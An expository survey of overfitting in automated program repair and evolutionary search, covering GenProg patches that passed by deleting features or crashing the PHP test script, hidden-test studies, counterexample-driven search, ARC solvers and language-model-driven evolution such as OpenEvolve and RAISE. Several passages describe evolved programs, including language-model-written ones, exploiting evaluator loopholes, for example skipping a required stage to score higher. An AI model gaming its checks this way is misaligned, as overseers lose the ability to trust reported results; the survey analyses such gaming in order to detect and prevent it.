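Many reported patches failed the tests that were supposed to validate them. GenProg produced 304 such patches, all for two programs, the image library libtiff and the PHP interpreter. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the interpreter that GenProg was patching. A patch could therefore crash the test script, and the surrounding software counted the crash as a success.

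Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 had the same effect as a single change that either deleted a piece of code or exited early, skipping everything after it. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made that test pass without affecting the others. In libtiff, for example, a faulty check for integer overflow rejected something in one test that it should have accepted. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run code. Other patches left programs unable to do routine jobs such as decompressing ordinary files.

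To test how well deletion works by itself, the researchers built Kali, which can only delete code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the three systems it imitates.

Evolution had little information to guide it in these experiments. For most defects, the original program failed only one test, so a patch that came close to fixing the fault scored no better than one that did nothing. The search for parity with XOR gates had the same problem.

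### Tests that the repair tools never saw

Qi and colleagues judged each patch by hand. Smith and colleagues instead measured overfitting with a second, independent set of tests, which real software rarely has. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs assigned in an introductory programming course, including one that finds the median of three numbers.

The instructor had written six to nine tests for each assignment, based on its description. The researchers added six to ten more, mostly generated by a tool that analyzes code, so that together they exercised every branch of a correct solution. They gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and hid the rest. Each tool tried to repair 778 faulty versions that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. It made 20 attempts per version with each of four test sets, which contained 25%, 50%, 75% or all of those tests.

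GenProg found at least one patch for 60% of the programs. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its original name, TrpAutoRepair, found at least one for 57%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the hidden tests, and the average was 69% for GenProg and 72% for RSRepair. Each program had few hidden tests, so a typical patch failed about two.

Even these figures overstate how well the repairs work, because a faulty program can pass many hidden tests before any repair. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, TrpAutoRepair was more likely to cause new failures on the hidden tests than to fix existing ones.

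Patches also generalized better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests. Patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. One possible reason is that the generated tests covered every branch of a correct solution, and such tests may miss the mistakes students make in their own versions.

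The tools' patches were no more overfitted than the students' own fixes. While working, the students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that derive patches by analyzing a program's logic rather than by evolution or random search. They tested these tools on the same student programs and a second collection.

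### Fixed, fresh and evolving test cases

Panait and Luke compared six ways of choosing test cases when a search can run only a few per candidate. They tested each method on four problems, with 50 runs per combination. Each run evolved 128 programs for 500 generations.

The simplest method picks test cases at random once and uses them throughout. A second method draws new cases for each generation, and a third draws new cases for each program. Fitness sharing also draws new cases for each generation, but it penalizes an error more when fewer other programs make it. On a yes-or-no task, a program loses a full point for a case that only it gets wrong, but 1/128 of a point for a case that all 128 programs get wrong.

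The last two methods evolve the test cases, as Hillis did. In plain coevolution, the programs are tested on the test set that did best in the previous generation, and the test sets are scored against the best program from that generation. Coevolution with sharing evolves individual cases instead of whole sets, and it weights errors as fitness sharing does.

The first problem was to find the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from sample points. The second was the 11-bit multiplexer, which uses three address bits to select one of eight data bits. The third was to guide a simulated ant along a broken trail of food from any starting point, and the fourth was four-bit parity.

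| Problem | Cases per test | Possible cases | Best methods | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 20 | Unlimited | Coevolution, fresh cases per generation, fitness sharing | Coevolution with sharing |
| Multiplexer | 16 | 2,048 | Fresh cases per program, fitness sharing | Coevolution |
| Ant | 10 | 4,096 | Coevolution, coevolution with sharing | Fixed cases |
| Parity | 8 | 16 | Coevolution with sharing, fitness sharing | Coevolution |

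No method was best on every problem, but fixed cases were never among the best. Panait and Luke advise against making fixed cases the first choice when robustness matters.

Drawing new test cases each generation covers far more of the input space than reusing a fixed set, for the same amount of testing. On the multiplexer, 16 fixed cases are less than 1% of all possible cases, while drawing 16 new ones in each of 500 generations covers about 98%. Yet drawing new cases ranked just below using fixed ones on this problem. When the cases change, a good program can score badly in a generation whose cases happen to be hard for it, and selection may then discard it.

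Coevolution was among the best methods on two problems and ranked last on the other two. Panait and Luke suspected that hard cases are too easy to find in the multiplexer and parity problems, so the tests improved faster than the programs could. This is the disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock studied. To check, Panait and Luke repeated the parity experiment with only two competing test sets and a mutation rate about ten times lower, and the programs became significantly better.

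Panait and Luke also found overfitting in the final choice of a program. After each run, they tested the best program from every generation on a second set of cases, chose the best of these, and measured it on a third set. On the ant problem, the programs chosen from runs with fixed cases and with both kinds of fresh cases did significantly worse on the third set than on the second. The search had never used the second set, but choosing the best of 500 programs on it still favored those that happened to do well on those particular cases.

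### Letting a solver look for failures

A test generator can produce unlimited inputs, but a test also needs the correct output for each input. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added generated tests to the repair of 224 real bugs in Java programs. The extra tests changed some patches but didn't turn incorrect patches into correct ones.

A likely reason is that the generator has to take its expected outputs from the faulty program. Such tests can stop a patch from breaking something that already works, but they can't show what the program should do where it is wrong, and some may record a wrong output as the right one.

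Counterexample-driven genetic programming avoids this problem when the specification is a logical formula. It combines evolution with a solver, a program that tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

1. Evolve programs until one passes all the current tests.
2. Combine that program with the specification in a formula that is true only for inputs on which the program is wrong.
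3. Ask the solver for an input that makes the formula true.
4. If it finds one, add that input to the tests and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, the program is correct on every input, and the search stops.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The specification requires the output to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The only test so far is a = 3, b = 1.

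| Program that passes the current tests | Input found by the solver | Program's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a | a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| If a is 0, return b; otherwise return a | a = 1, b = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| If a is less than b, return b; otherwise return a | None exists | – | – |

The second program is overfitted to the two tests that exist at that point. The third is correct for all whole numbers, which no finite set of tests could establish alone. The solver would also return the one input that fails for the first section's AND program, which ignores its tenth bit. Evolving tests could find that input only by chance.

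The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, the solver will accept as correct a program that always returns an empty list. Much real software has no complete formal specification.

The solver can always settle the question in principle when inputs have a fixed number of bits, but the time needed can grow exponentially with that number. For whole numbers of unlimited size, no algorithm can settle every question that involves multiplication. The solver may also be able to check only a limited number of loop repetitions. If it runs out of time, the search has neither a new test nor a proof that the candidate is correct.

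Even a perfect supply of counterexamples doesn't guarantee a solution. Qi and colleagues did something close to this loop by hand. They repaired GenProg's faulty test scripts, added a test that exposed each incorrect patch, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, and all 13 were wrong. When the researchers added two more tests to expose these patches and ran GenProg again, it found none.

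One explanation is that GenProg can't build most of the patches it needs. Another repair system, SPR, searches a set of possible patches that includes correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could produce only three of those. The other explanation is that GenProg's search is too inefficient to find the correct patches it can build. With the stronger tests, GenProg produced no patches instead of wrong ones, which is safer but leaves the bugs in place.

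### Disturbances that disappear inside a program

A fault inside a program doesn't always affect its output. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, argues from this that software in general isn't fragile. He evolved ten programs to calculate the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Each program is a tree of operations, where values enter at the leaves, pass through one operation after another, and leave at the root.

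Langdon let the searches run for 1,000 generations without limiting the size of the trees. The resulting trees had 771 to 131,159 elements and were 33 to 663 levels deep. He then disturbed the value at every position in every tree while the program ran, for each of the 20 numbers. In one experiment he added 1 to the value, and in another he replaced it with a random 32-bit integer. The output stayed the same in 99.7% of the 9,743,720 runs with random replacements.

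Adding 1 had almost the same effect as a random replacement because of how the disturbances stopped. Some reached a multiplication by zero, which always gives zero. Most of the rest reached a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if that answer doesn't exist, so changing one invalid request to another makes no difference.

Langdon's more general explanation is that operations discard information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so you can't tell from the result which numbers were added. The deeper a disturbance starts, the more such operations it passes through. In his trees, the chance that it survived fell by 18% to 28% with each level, and no disturbance that began more than 31 levels below the root changed the output.

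A disturbance stops only where an operation gives the same result for the old value and the new one. An operation can discard information without doing this. Exact addition passes on any change to one of its inputs. If either number in 3 + 5 rises by 1, for example, the sum becomes 9. An XOR gate turns two bits into one, but flipping either input always flips its output, so a single fault at any depth in a parity circuit built as a tree of XOR gates reaches the output. How often disturbances stop depends on the operations and on the other values, so Langdon's 99.7% doesn't apply to software in general.

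The figure also depends on tree size. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of positions affected at least one output when disturbed, compared with 0.03% in a tree of 53,305 elements. Much of the code in the large trees probably has little influence on the result, like the junk code that makes self-copying programs tolerate mutations.

The experiments also don't show that the programs tolerate a changed input. Langdon disturbed one value at a time, whereas a new input changes every leaf that reads it and usually changes the correct answer too. Disturbances also died out in the five of the ten trees that didn't calculate all 20 Fibonacci numbers correctly, so a program can keep the same output when disturbed even if that output is wrong.

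The effect that protects a program from faults also makes them harder to detect by testing. If the chance that a fault survives falls by 22% per level, which is within Langdon's range, a fault 20 levels below the output changes the output in about 0.7% of runs. A tester who checks the value five levels above the fault would notice it in about 29% of runs. Langdon warns that tests may all miss a fault that later affects a customer. He suggests checking values inside a program, within about five to seven levels of a possible fault.

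A harmful mutation deep inside a tree often leaves every test result unchanged, so neither a tester nor selection can detect it, and a search that accepts ties will keep it. Useful mutations at that depth are just as hard to detect, so Langdon recommends either limiting the depth of mutations or measuring fitness closer to them.

### Choosing among programs that fit every example

When several programs pass every test, choosing between them requires another criterion. Qi and colleagues point to Prophet, a repair system that ranks possible patches by features learned from developers' successful fixes. Prophet produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with two for GenProg, though the systems may also differ in which patches they can build.

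The problem is especially severe in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes FairlySymbolic, an evolutionary solver with no neural network that was entered in the 2026 competition.

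Each candidate has three parts that evolve together. A parser divides the grid into objects, a program of up to five rules changes them, and a projector draws the resulting grid. A rule might select the largest object and move it left, or select everything except the background and color it gray.

Candidates that don't yet fit all the examples compete first on the number of examples they reproduce exactly. Ties go to the candidate with the smaller error on its worst example, then to the one with the smaller average error. The error measures differences in the number, color, shape and position of objects as well as in individual cells, so a nearly correct grid scores better than a useless one. GenProg had no intermediate scores for most of the defects it tried to repair.

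Once a program reproduces every example, the solver takes three further steps to decide which answers to submit:

1. It searches for shorter programs, each time allowing one rule fewer than in the shortest program found so far. It stops when a search finds nothing or the time runs out.
2. It checks whether the programs depend on a color that appears in the input of only one example. To do this, it temporarily removes any rule that uses such a color to select objects or to decide whether to act. If the program then fails an example, it gets a penalty that counts for more than its length.
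3. It transposes or mirrors all the example grids, evolves new programs for the transformed puzzle, and turns their answers back to the original orientation. The most common answer that differs from the first choice becomes the second attempt. If at least two of the new programs agree on that answer and none supports the first choice, the two attempts swap places.

Suppose green appears in only one of three examples, and two programs fit all three. The first program has two rules, including "turn green objects red". The second has three rules, including "turn the smallest object red", none of which involve green. Without its green rule, the first program fails the example that contains green, so the second ranks higher despite being longer. This ranking is sensible if the puzzle is about size, but wrong if green has a special meaning.

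The color check perturbs the program, while the third step perturbs the examples by mirroring both the input and the output. Each example stays correct, so nobody has to supply a new answer. The step tests whether separate searches, starting from different views of the same puzzle, arrive at the same answer. The solver doesn't require the original program to work on the mirrored grids, because a program that correctly moves objects left would fail where they have to move right.

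The table gives the results with 64 minutes per puzzle. A puzzle counts as fitted if the solver found a program that reproduces every example, and as solved if either attempt was right for every test input.

| Set of puzzles | Puzzles | Fitted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training | 400 | 258 | 197 |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 400 | 164 | 110 |
| ARC-AGI-2, training, new puzzles only | 233 | 55 | 20 |
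| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 120 | 10 | 3 |

On the hidden puzzles of the competition, which belong to ARC-AGI-2, the solver also scored 2.5%. Neural systems do much better on both versions.

The difference between fitted and solved puzzles doesn't exactly measure overfitting, because a program that misses one example can still give the right answer to the test. In one experiment, random search solved 107 puzzles but fitted only 98. Still, more searching mostly produced programs that fit the examples without solving the puzzle. When the time per puzzle rose from 14 to 64 minutes, the solver fitted 18 more of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but solved only seven more. For ARC-AGI-2, it fitted three more but solved no additional ones.

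Short programs were much more reliable than long ones. In shorter runs on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, one-rule programs solved 95% of the puzzles they fitted, compared with 77% for two rules, 64% for three and 47% for four or more. Favole and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove extra rules cause overfitting. Harder puzzles may need longer programs, and many more long programs than short ones could fit by accident.

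Other evidence on program length is mixed. Panait and Luke cite one study in which rewarding shortness made programs more general and another in which it made them less robust. Smith and colleagues found that trimming unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches didn't reduce overfitting. Deleting a feature is one of the simplest possible patches, but it is usually wrong. A preference for short programs helps only if the correct rule is short in the language that the search uses. FairlySymbolic uses a language built around objects, shapes and directions, so the correct rule is more likely to be short for ARC puzzles than for bug repairs.

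Favole and colleagues tested some parts of their solver by removing them. With two minutes per puzzle, the full version solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It solved 153 when it scored candidates only by how many examples they reproduced exactly. Random search solved 107, or 92 without the local improvements that normally follow a search. But they didn't remove the search for shorter programs, the color check or the transformed grids, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Allowing a second attempt raised the number of solved evaluation puzzles from 103 to 110, but that attempt doesn't always come from the transformed grids.

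These steps can't detect some mistakes. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the evolved program reproduced all four examples by extending lines from isolated cells until they hit another object. The test grid had additional cells in line with some of the isolated ones, so the program drew connections that didn't belong there. Mirroring the examples would not have exposed the mistake, because the mirrored grids have no such additional cells either. Adding one to an example could expose it, but checking the program's answer would require the correct output for the new grid, which depends on the rule the solver has yet to find.

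## Programs evolved by language models

GenProg could only delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program, whereas a language model can write new code. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose edits to a program and an evolutionary search selects among the results. The search still keeps whatever scores well on its tests, so overfitting remains a problem. In the most direct experiment on this problem, an evolved rule for packing items into bins did worse than a simple textbook rule when the mix of item sizes changed. When inputs that made the current best rule fail were added to the tests, waste fell by almost half.

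### The search loop

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, explain that a user gives AlphaEvolve a problem description, a starting program and a function that scores any proposed solution. The search then works roughly as follows:

1. Pick one or more earlier programs from an archive.
2. Put them in a prompt with the problem description and their test results, and ask a language model for a new or improved program.
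3. Run the new program on the tests and score it.
4. Store the program and its score in the archive. Return to step 1 until a score is high enough or the budget runs out.

The archive keeps several kinds of good programs and divides them among separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't replace all the others. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of the main ideas. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later compared it with two other open systems, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. GEPA picks parents that do well on different tests, and runs the full set of tests on a new program only if it first does better on a small batch. ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs become parents.

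Random mutations are made without regard to a program's purpose, whereas a language model can use error messages, change several lines consistently and bring in methods from other fields. One GEPA solution used Hamilton's method, a way of allotting seats in a legislature, to decide how many copies of each part of an AI model to place on a group of processors.

The model may also reproduce a solution from its training data. On one database problem, OpenEvolve started from random schedules and arrived at the best published method. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably seen the paper that introduced that method.

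As in any evolutionary search, the score determines which programs survive. One of their tasks was to reorder a table so that a language model processing its rows could reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was

0.5 × (share of text reused) + 0.5 / (1 + runtime)

If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from three seconds to one adds 0.125 to the score, as much as raising the share of reused text by 25 percentage points. A search with this score would accept a method that gave up 20 points of reuse to save those two seconds, even if the user preferred the reuse. In the run, the share stayed about the same and the runtime fell to a third.

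### One object that can be checked exactly

Some searches need a program to work only once. If the goal is to find a set of points with a certain property, and the program finds one, it doesn't matter whether the program would work on any other problem. The set is also a valid answer even if moving one point would destroy the property.

*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for a set of points with whole-number coordinates that passes a test. A set fails the test if someone can split it into two groups whose convex hulls, the smallest convex shapes that contain them, share a point with whole-number coordinates. The corners of a 1 × 1 square pass because the diagonals cross at (½, ½), while those of a 2 × 2 square fail because the diagonals cross at (1, 1). Mathematicians know of sets that pass with 10 points in three dimensions and 20 in four, but nobody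 knows whether a set can pass with 11 points in three dimensions or 21 in four.

The main danger in such a search is a faulty check, so Xu and colleagues let the language model change only four functions in the code. Each program could use a checking function up to 1,000 times and return up to 32 sets of points. A separate evaluator then recomputed everything from the coordinates. It checked that the points were distinct and had whole-number coordinates, that none lay inside the convex hull of the others, and that the set had the target size. It also counted the shared points that made the set fail.

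A set of the right size and shape scored 1 if it had no shared points and 0.50 + 0.49/(1 + k) if it had k of them. The score rose from 0.66 with two shared points to 0.745 with one, so the search could make gradual progress. A program's fitness was the score of its best single set, which kept it from earning a high score by combining the size of one set with the validity of another.

The best sets in three and four dimensions each had one shared point, so they came close but didn't answer either question. A simple search that moved one point at a time did equally well, reaching one shared point in 27 of 1,000 attempts in three dimensions and 25 of 1,000 in four. The two methods used different amounts of computation and searched different regions, so this isn't a fair test of their efficiency.

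### Procedures that must not depend on labels

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on three open problems, aiming for a procedure that works on many mathematical objects. One problem is whether it is always possible to reconstruct a network from a set of copies that each lack a different point.

The numbers attached to the points of a network are arbitrary. A program might pass a test only because point 1 happens to have the most links, then fail when the points are renumbered. To prevent this, Bérczi typically scored each program on several random relabelings of the same object and kept the lowest score, or something close to it. Relabeling is a convenient perturbation because the evaluator can recognize a correct answer under any labels. Relabeling doesn't test whether the program works on larger or different networks,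 so Bérczi also included objects that he expected to be difficult.

The second problem concerns Latin squares, n × n grids in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. Each square is either even or odd, depending on how its rows and columns are arranged. The conjecture is that when n is even, the numbers of even and odd squares differ. One approach is to pair as many even squares as possible with odd ones and study those left over.

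A program that pairs even squares with odd ones must give back the original square when applied twice. Bérczi required this on the test squares and ranked only the programs that met the requirement, by how often they turned an even square into an odd one or the reverse. Otherwise, a program could score 100% without pairing the squares, by turning every even square into the same odd square and every odd square into the same even square.

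The third problem, Rota's basis conjecture, is about rearranging sets of vectors into a grid whose columns all meet a condition. Programs so rarely made every column valid that Bérczi gave partial credit for each valid one. Without partial credit, nearly every program would have scored the same, as most of GenProg's patches did.

He ran about ten searches per problem, each lasting from a few hours to two days. Between searches, he changed the tests and the scoring to close loopholes that earlier programs had exploited. The resulting procedures suggest conjectures but don't prove them.

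### Algorithms for changing workloads

A scheduling algorithm for a data center will face workloads that no one has recorded yet. Cheng and colleagues evolved programs for 11 similar problems, mostly with OpenEvolve. The table below gives the results for six of them.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run jobs on interruptible cloud machines in one region | Best published policy | 7% greater savings on average |
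| The same task in several regions | Adapted version of that policy | 26% lower cost |
| Balance the load of an AI model across processors | Unpublished program from an AI lab | Similar balance, 5 times faster |
| Reorder tables for a language model | Published method | Similar reuse, 3 times faster |
| Order database transactions in advance | Published method for a related task | 34% shorter schedule |
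| Copy data between cloud regions | Best published method | Same cost |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper's summary table gives a speedup of 2 instead of 5 for load balancing and 3.9 instead of 3 for table reordering, and an improvement of 20% instead of 34% for transactions.

The cloud task shows how an evolved algorithm can come to depend on its tests. Cloud companies sell spare machines at a discount of 60% to 90% but can take them back at any time, and each switch to a new machine requires setup time. The published policy is designed to keep a job on schedule. For example, an eight-hour job with a ten-hour deadline should have four hours of work done after five hours. If the job is behind, the policy takes any spare machine available. If setup takes 12 minutes and the company takes the machine back after 15, the job gains only three minutes of work.

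The evolved policy uses recent availability to estimate whether a cheap machine is likely to last. If it isn't, and there is time to spare, the policy waits. This saves money when recent availability predicts future availability, but the policy's thresholds may suit only the patterns in its tests. When Cheng and colleagues evolved policies on a single pattern of availability, the policies did worse on other patterns. To reduce this risk for the main result, they used only 30% of the recorded patterns during the search, but they measured the final policy on the full set, which apparently includes those 30%.

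The load-balancing task involves a similar risk. The AI model has many parts called experts, some busier than others. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and assigns them to processors in a zigzag order. With two processors, six experts would go to processors 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in that order. The starting program instead gave each expert to the least busy processor that still had room.

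| Loads of the six experts | Zigzag | Less busy processor first |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 11 and 10 | 11 and 10 |
| 10, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 15 and 8 | 13 and 10 |

On the first set of loads, the shortcut does not worsen the balance. On the second, it leaves one processor with almost twice as much work as the other. The real program also copies overloaded experts, which reduces such gaps. Still, Cheng and colleagues measured its balance on load changes from only two datasets, and a test set containing only loads like the first set would not have shown the difference.

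Cheng and colleagues also found programs that exploited the evaluator. In a task about detecting failures in groups of AI agents, some candidates scored higher by skipping a required stage. GenProg's empty lists exploited the same kind of loophole. The researchers had a language model classify 420 search records to estimate how common different failures were. About a third of the failures were programs that didn't run or exceeded their budget, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. About a sixth were programs that ran but had other flaws, including overfitting and exploiting loopholes.

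Their main advice is to use varied workloads that include unusual cases, and to keep some workloads out of the search. They also recommend scoring correctness, speed and robustness together and adding adversarial tests, which are inputs chosen to make a program fail. To save time, a search can screen candidates with a fast approximate test and run the slow, accurate tests only on the best ones. In the later comparison, Cheng and colleagues add that detailed feedback can encourage overfitting. This may be because a language model given a separate score for each workload can write a special case for the lowest-scoring one in a single edit.

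The comparison also shows why one successful search is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues ran each system three times on each task, for 100 steps each time. On the single-region cloud task with GPT-5, the published policy had a cost of 101.7. OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 and ShinkaEvolve 107.2, and only GEPA beat the policy, with 99.1. OpenEvolve's earlier 7% advantage came from a 400-step run with a different combination of models.

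### Evolving against difficult inputs

None of these case studies compares the same search with and without perturbed inputs. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, did make that comparison. Their main task was online bin packing. Items arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each one into a bin immediately, without exceeding the bin's capacity. The waste is

(bins used − lower limit) / lower limit

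where the lower limit is the total size of the items divided by the capacity, rounded up. A rule that uses 103 bins when the limit is 100 has a waste of 3%.

The search started with five training instances of 5,000 items each. All five drew their item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a standard bell-like or skewed curve, and used bins with a capacity of 200. RAISE alternates between improving the rules and making the tests harder:

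1. A language model writes and modifies rules for five generations.
2. A small evolutionary search, without a language model, looks for a mix of item sizes on which the current best rule wastes the most. The mix may differ from a training instance only by a set amount.
3. RAISE adds an instance with that mix to the tests, rescores all the rules on the larger set and returns to step 1.

This resembles Hillis's evolving tests, except that an archive keeps every difficult instance. Each rule's score is its average over all instances in the set. Liu and colleagues wanted worst-case performance, but they say that scoring each rule by its lowest result made selection unstable, because a single unusual instance could dominate it.

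The final rules were tested on five other distributions of item sizes, with 1,000 to 10,000 items and capacities from 100 to 400. The table compares RAISE with a version without the search for difficult instances.

| Item sizes | Waste without difficult instances | Waste with them |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.94% | 2.54% |
| Normal | 5.32% | 2.85% |
| Lognormal | 1.40% | 1.45% |
| Exponential | 1.21% | 0.48% |
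| Triangular | 5.11% | 2.43% |
| Average | 3.60% | 1.95% |

The difficult instances lowered the waste on four distributions and raised it very slightly on the fifth. Best Fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, averages 2.10% waste on the same tests. The robust rule was only slightly better than Best Fit, which needs no training, and the rule evolved without difficult instances was much worse.

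The robust rule also has a lot in common with Best Fit. It favors bins with little space left and gives a large bonus for filling a bin exactly. It mostly measures the leftover space as a fraction of the space before the item was placed, not in absolute units. Rules that use absolute units can fail when item sizes change. For example, a rule that avoids leaving gaps smaller than 20 works well if every item is at least that big, but it wastes space if many items are smaller.

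### How reliable the packing result is

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated searches. They also tested EoH, an earlier system that evolves rules with a language model. EoH is nearly the same method as RAISE without difficult instances, and both used the same training data and number of model calls. Yet EoH's rule averaged about 5.45% waste, compared with 3.60% for RAISE without difficult instances. That difference is larger than the one between RAISE with and without difficult instances, so chance could account for much of the apparent benefit of including them.

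The effect of the limit on item-size changes is also unclear. Liu and colleagues tried four limits on tests with 5,000 items and a capacity of 200:

| Limit | Average waste |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.86% |
| 0.002 | 1.67% |
| 0.005 | 2.02% |
| 0.010 | 1.93% |

If the limit applies to the average change in the share of items of each size, then a limit of 0.002 lets 20% of the items change size, and a limit of 0.010 allows any mix of sizes. The main results use 0.002, which did best on these tests. Because the tests are part of the set that produced the main results, the reported average probably overstates the method's performance a little.

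Two further versions of RAISE dropped the limit in ways that the paper describes almost identically. They averaged 2.01% and 5.96% waste. The first result suggests that the limit hardly matters, but Liu and colleagues attribute the second to extreme instances that pushed the search away from typical cases.

On exponential item sizes, EoH's waste is 5.30%, compared with 0.27% for one version of RAISE. The abstract's claim that earlier methods degrade by up to 19 times when the inputs change is based on this comparison, which doesn't show how much any one method's results worsen after a change.

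Liu and colleagues say that RAISE remains competitive on the original kind of instance, but their tables don't include Weibull items, so readers can't check whether greater robustness came with worse performance there. Readers can check this for the two other tasks, scheduling jobs on machines and routing vehicles, because some of the tests resemble the training instances. Lower scores are better in both tasks.

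| Test similar to the training instances | EoH | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 20 jobs on 10 machines, uniform job times | 1.2456 | 1.2378 |
| Routing 10 vehicles, uniform customer demand | 0.9297 | 0.9345 |

RAISE was 0.6% better in scheduling and 0.5% worse in routing. With only five test instances in each case, neither difference means much. RAISE's advantage on changed inputs was also small in these tasks, at most 1.2% when averaged over all the distributions for a given number of machines or vehicles.

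The extra tests added little to the cost. RAISE evaluated rules on instances about 17,900 times, compared with 5,000 for EoH, but both made 1,000 calls to the language model, at an estimated cost of about $1.80.

### Other ways to find difficult inputs

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) started with a method that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The method sends small flows along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest. It is fast, but it works badly when many small flows use up capacity that a few large ones need. The researchers used a tool for analyzing algorithms to find inputs that caused such failures. They then used those inputs in a search based on FunSearch, another system in which a language model rewrites programs.

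Their final system's worst-case result was about 28 times better than FunSearch's, and they report that average performance also improved and runtime stayed the same. But besides testing on difficult inputs, the system also gave the language model suggestions for fixing failures and evolved separate algorithms for different kinds of traffic. One of these algorithms gives capacity to large flows first. Karimi and colleagues note that it is slower than the original and may do worse on ordinary traffic, so an operator should use it only for traffic that suits it.

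In another test, adding only difficult inputs to FunSearch produced algorithms with better worst-case performance on other difficult inputs that the search hadn't used. All of these inputs came from analyzing the starting algorithm, because the tool that finds them needs a mathematical model of each algorithm and the language models couldn't supply one. A later algorithm with a new weakness could therefore pass. RAISE addresses this problem by searching for failures of the current best rule, though it can miss them too.

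An input on which every algorithm fails doesn't help a search choose between them, as in the disengaged populations that Cartlidge and Bullock studied. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a system that looks for inputs on which two algorithms perform differently. For each pair, a language model writes code that generates and modifies inputs, and an evolutionary search keeps those on which the first algorithm does worst relative to the second. The search then repeats with the roles swapped. If only one of the algorithms comes out ahead, the system treats it as the clear winner, although the other may be better on inputs that the search didn't find.
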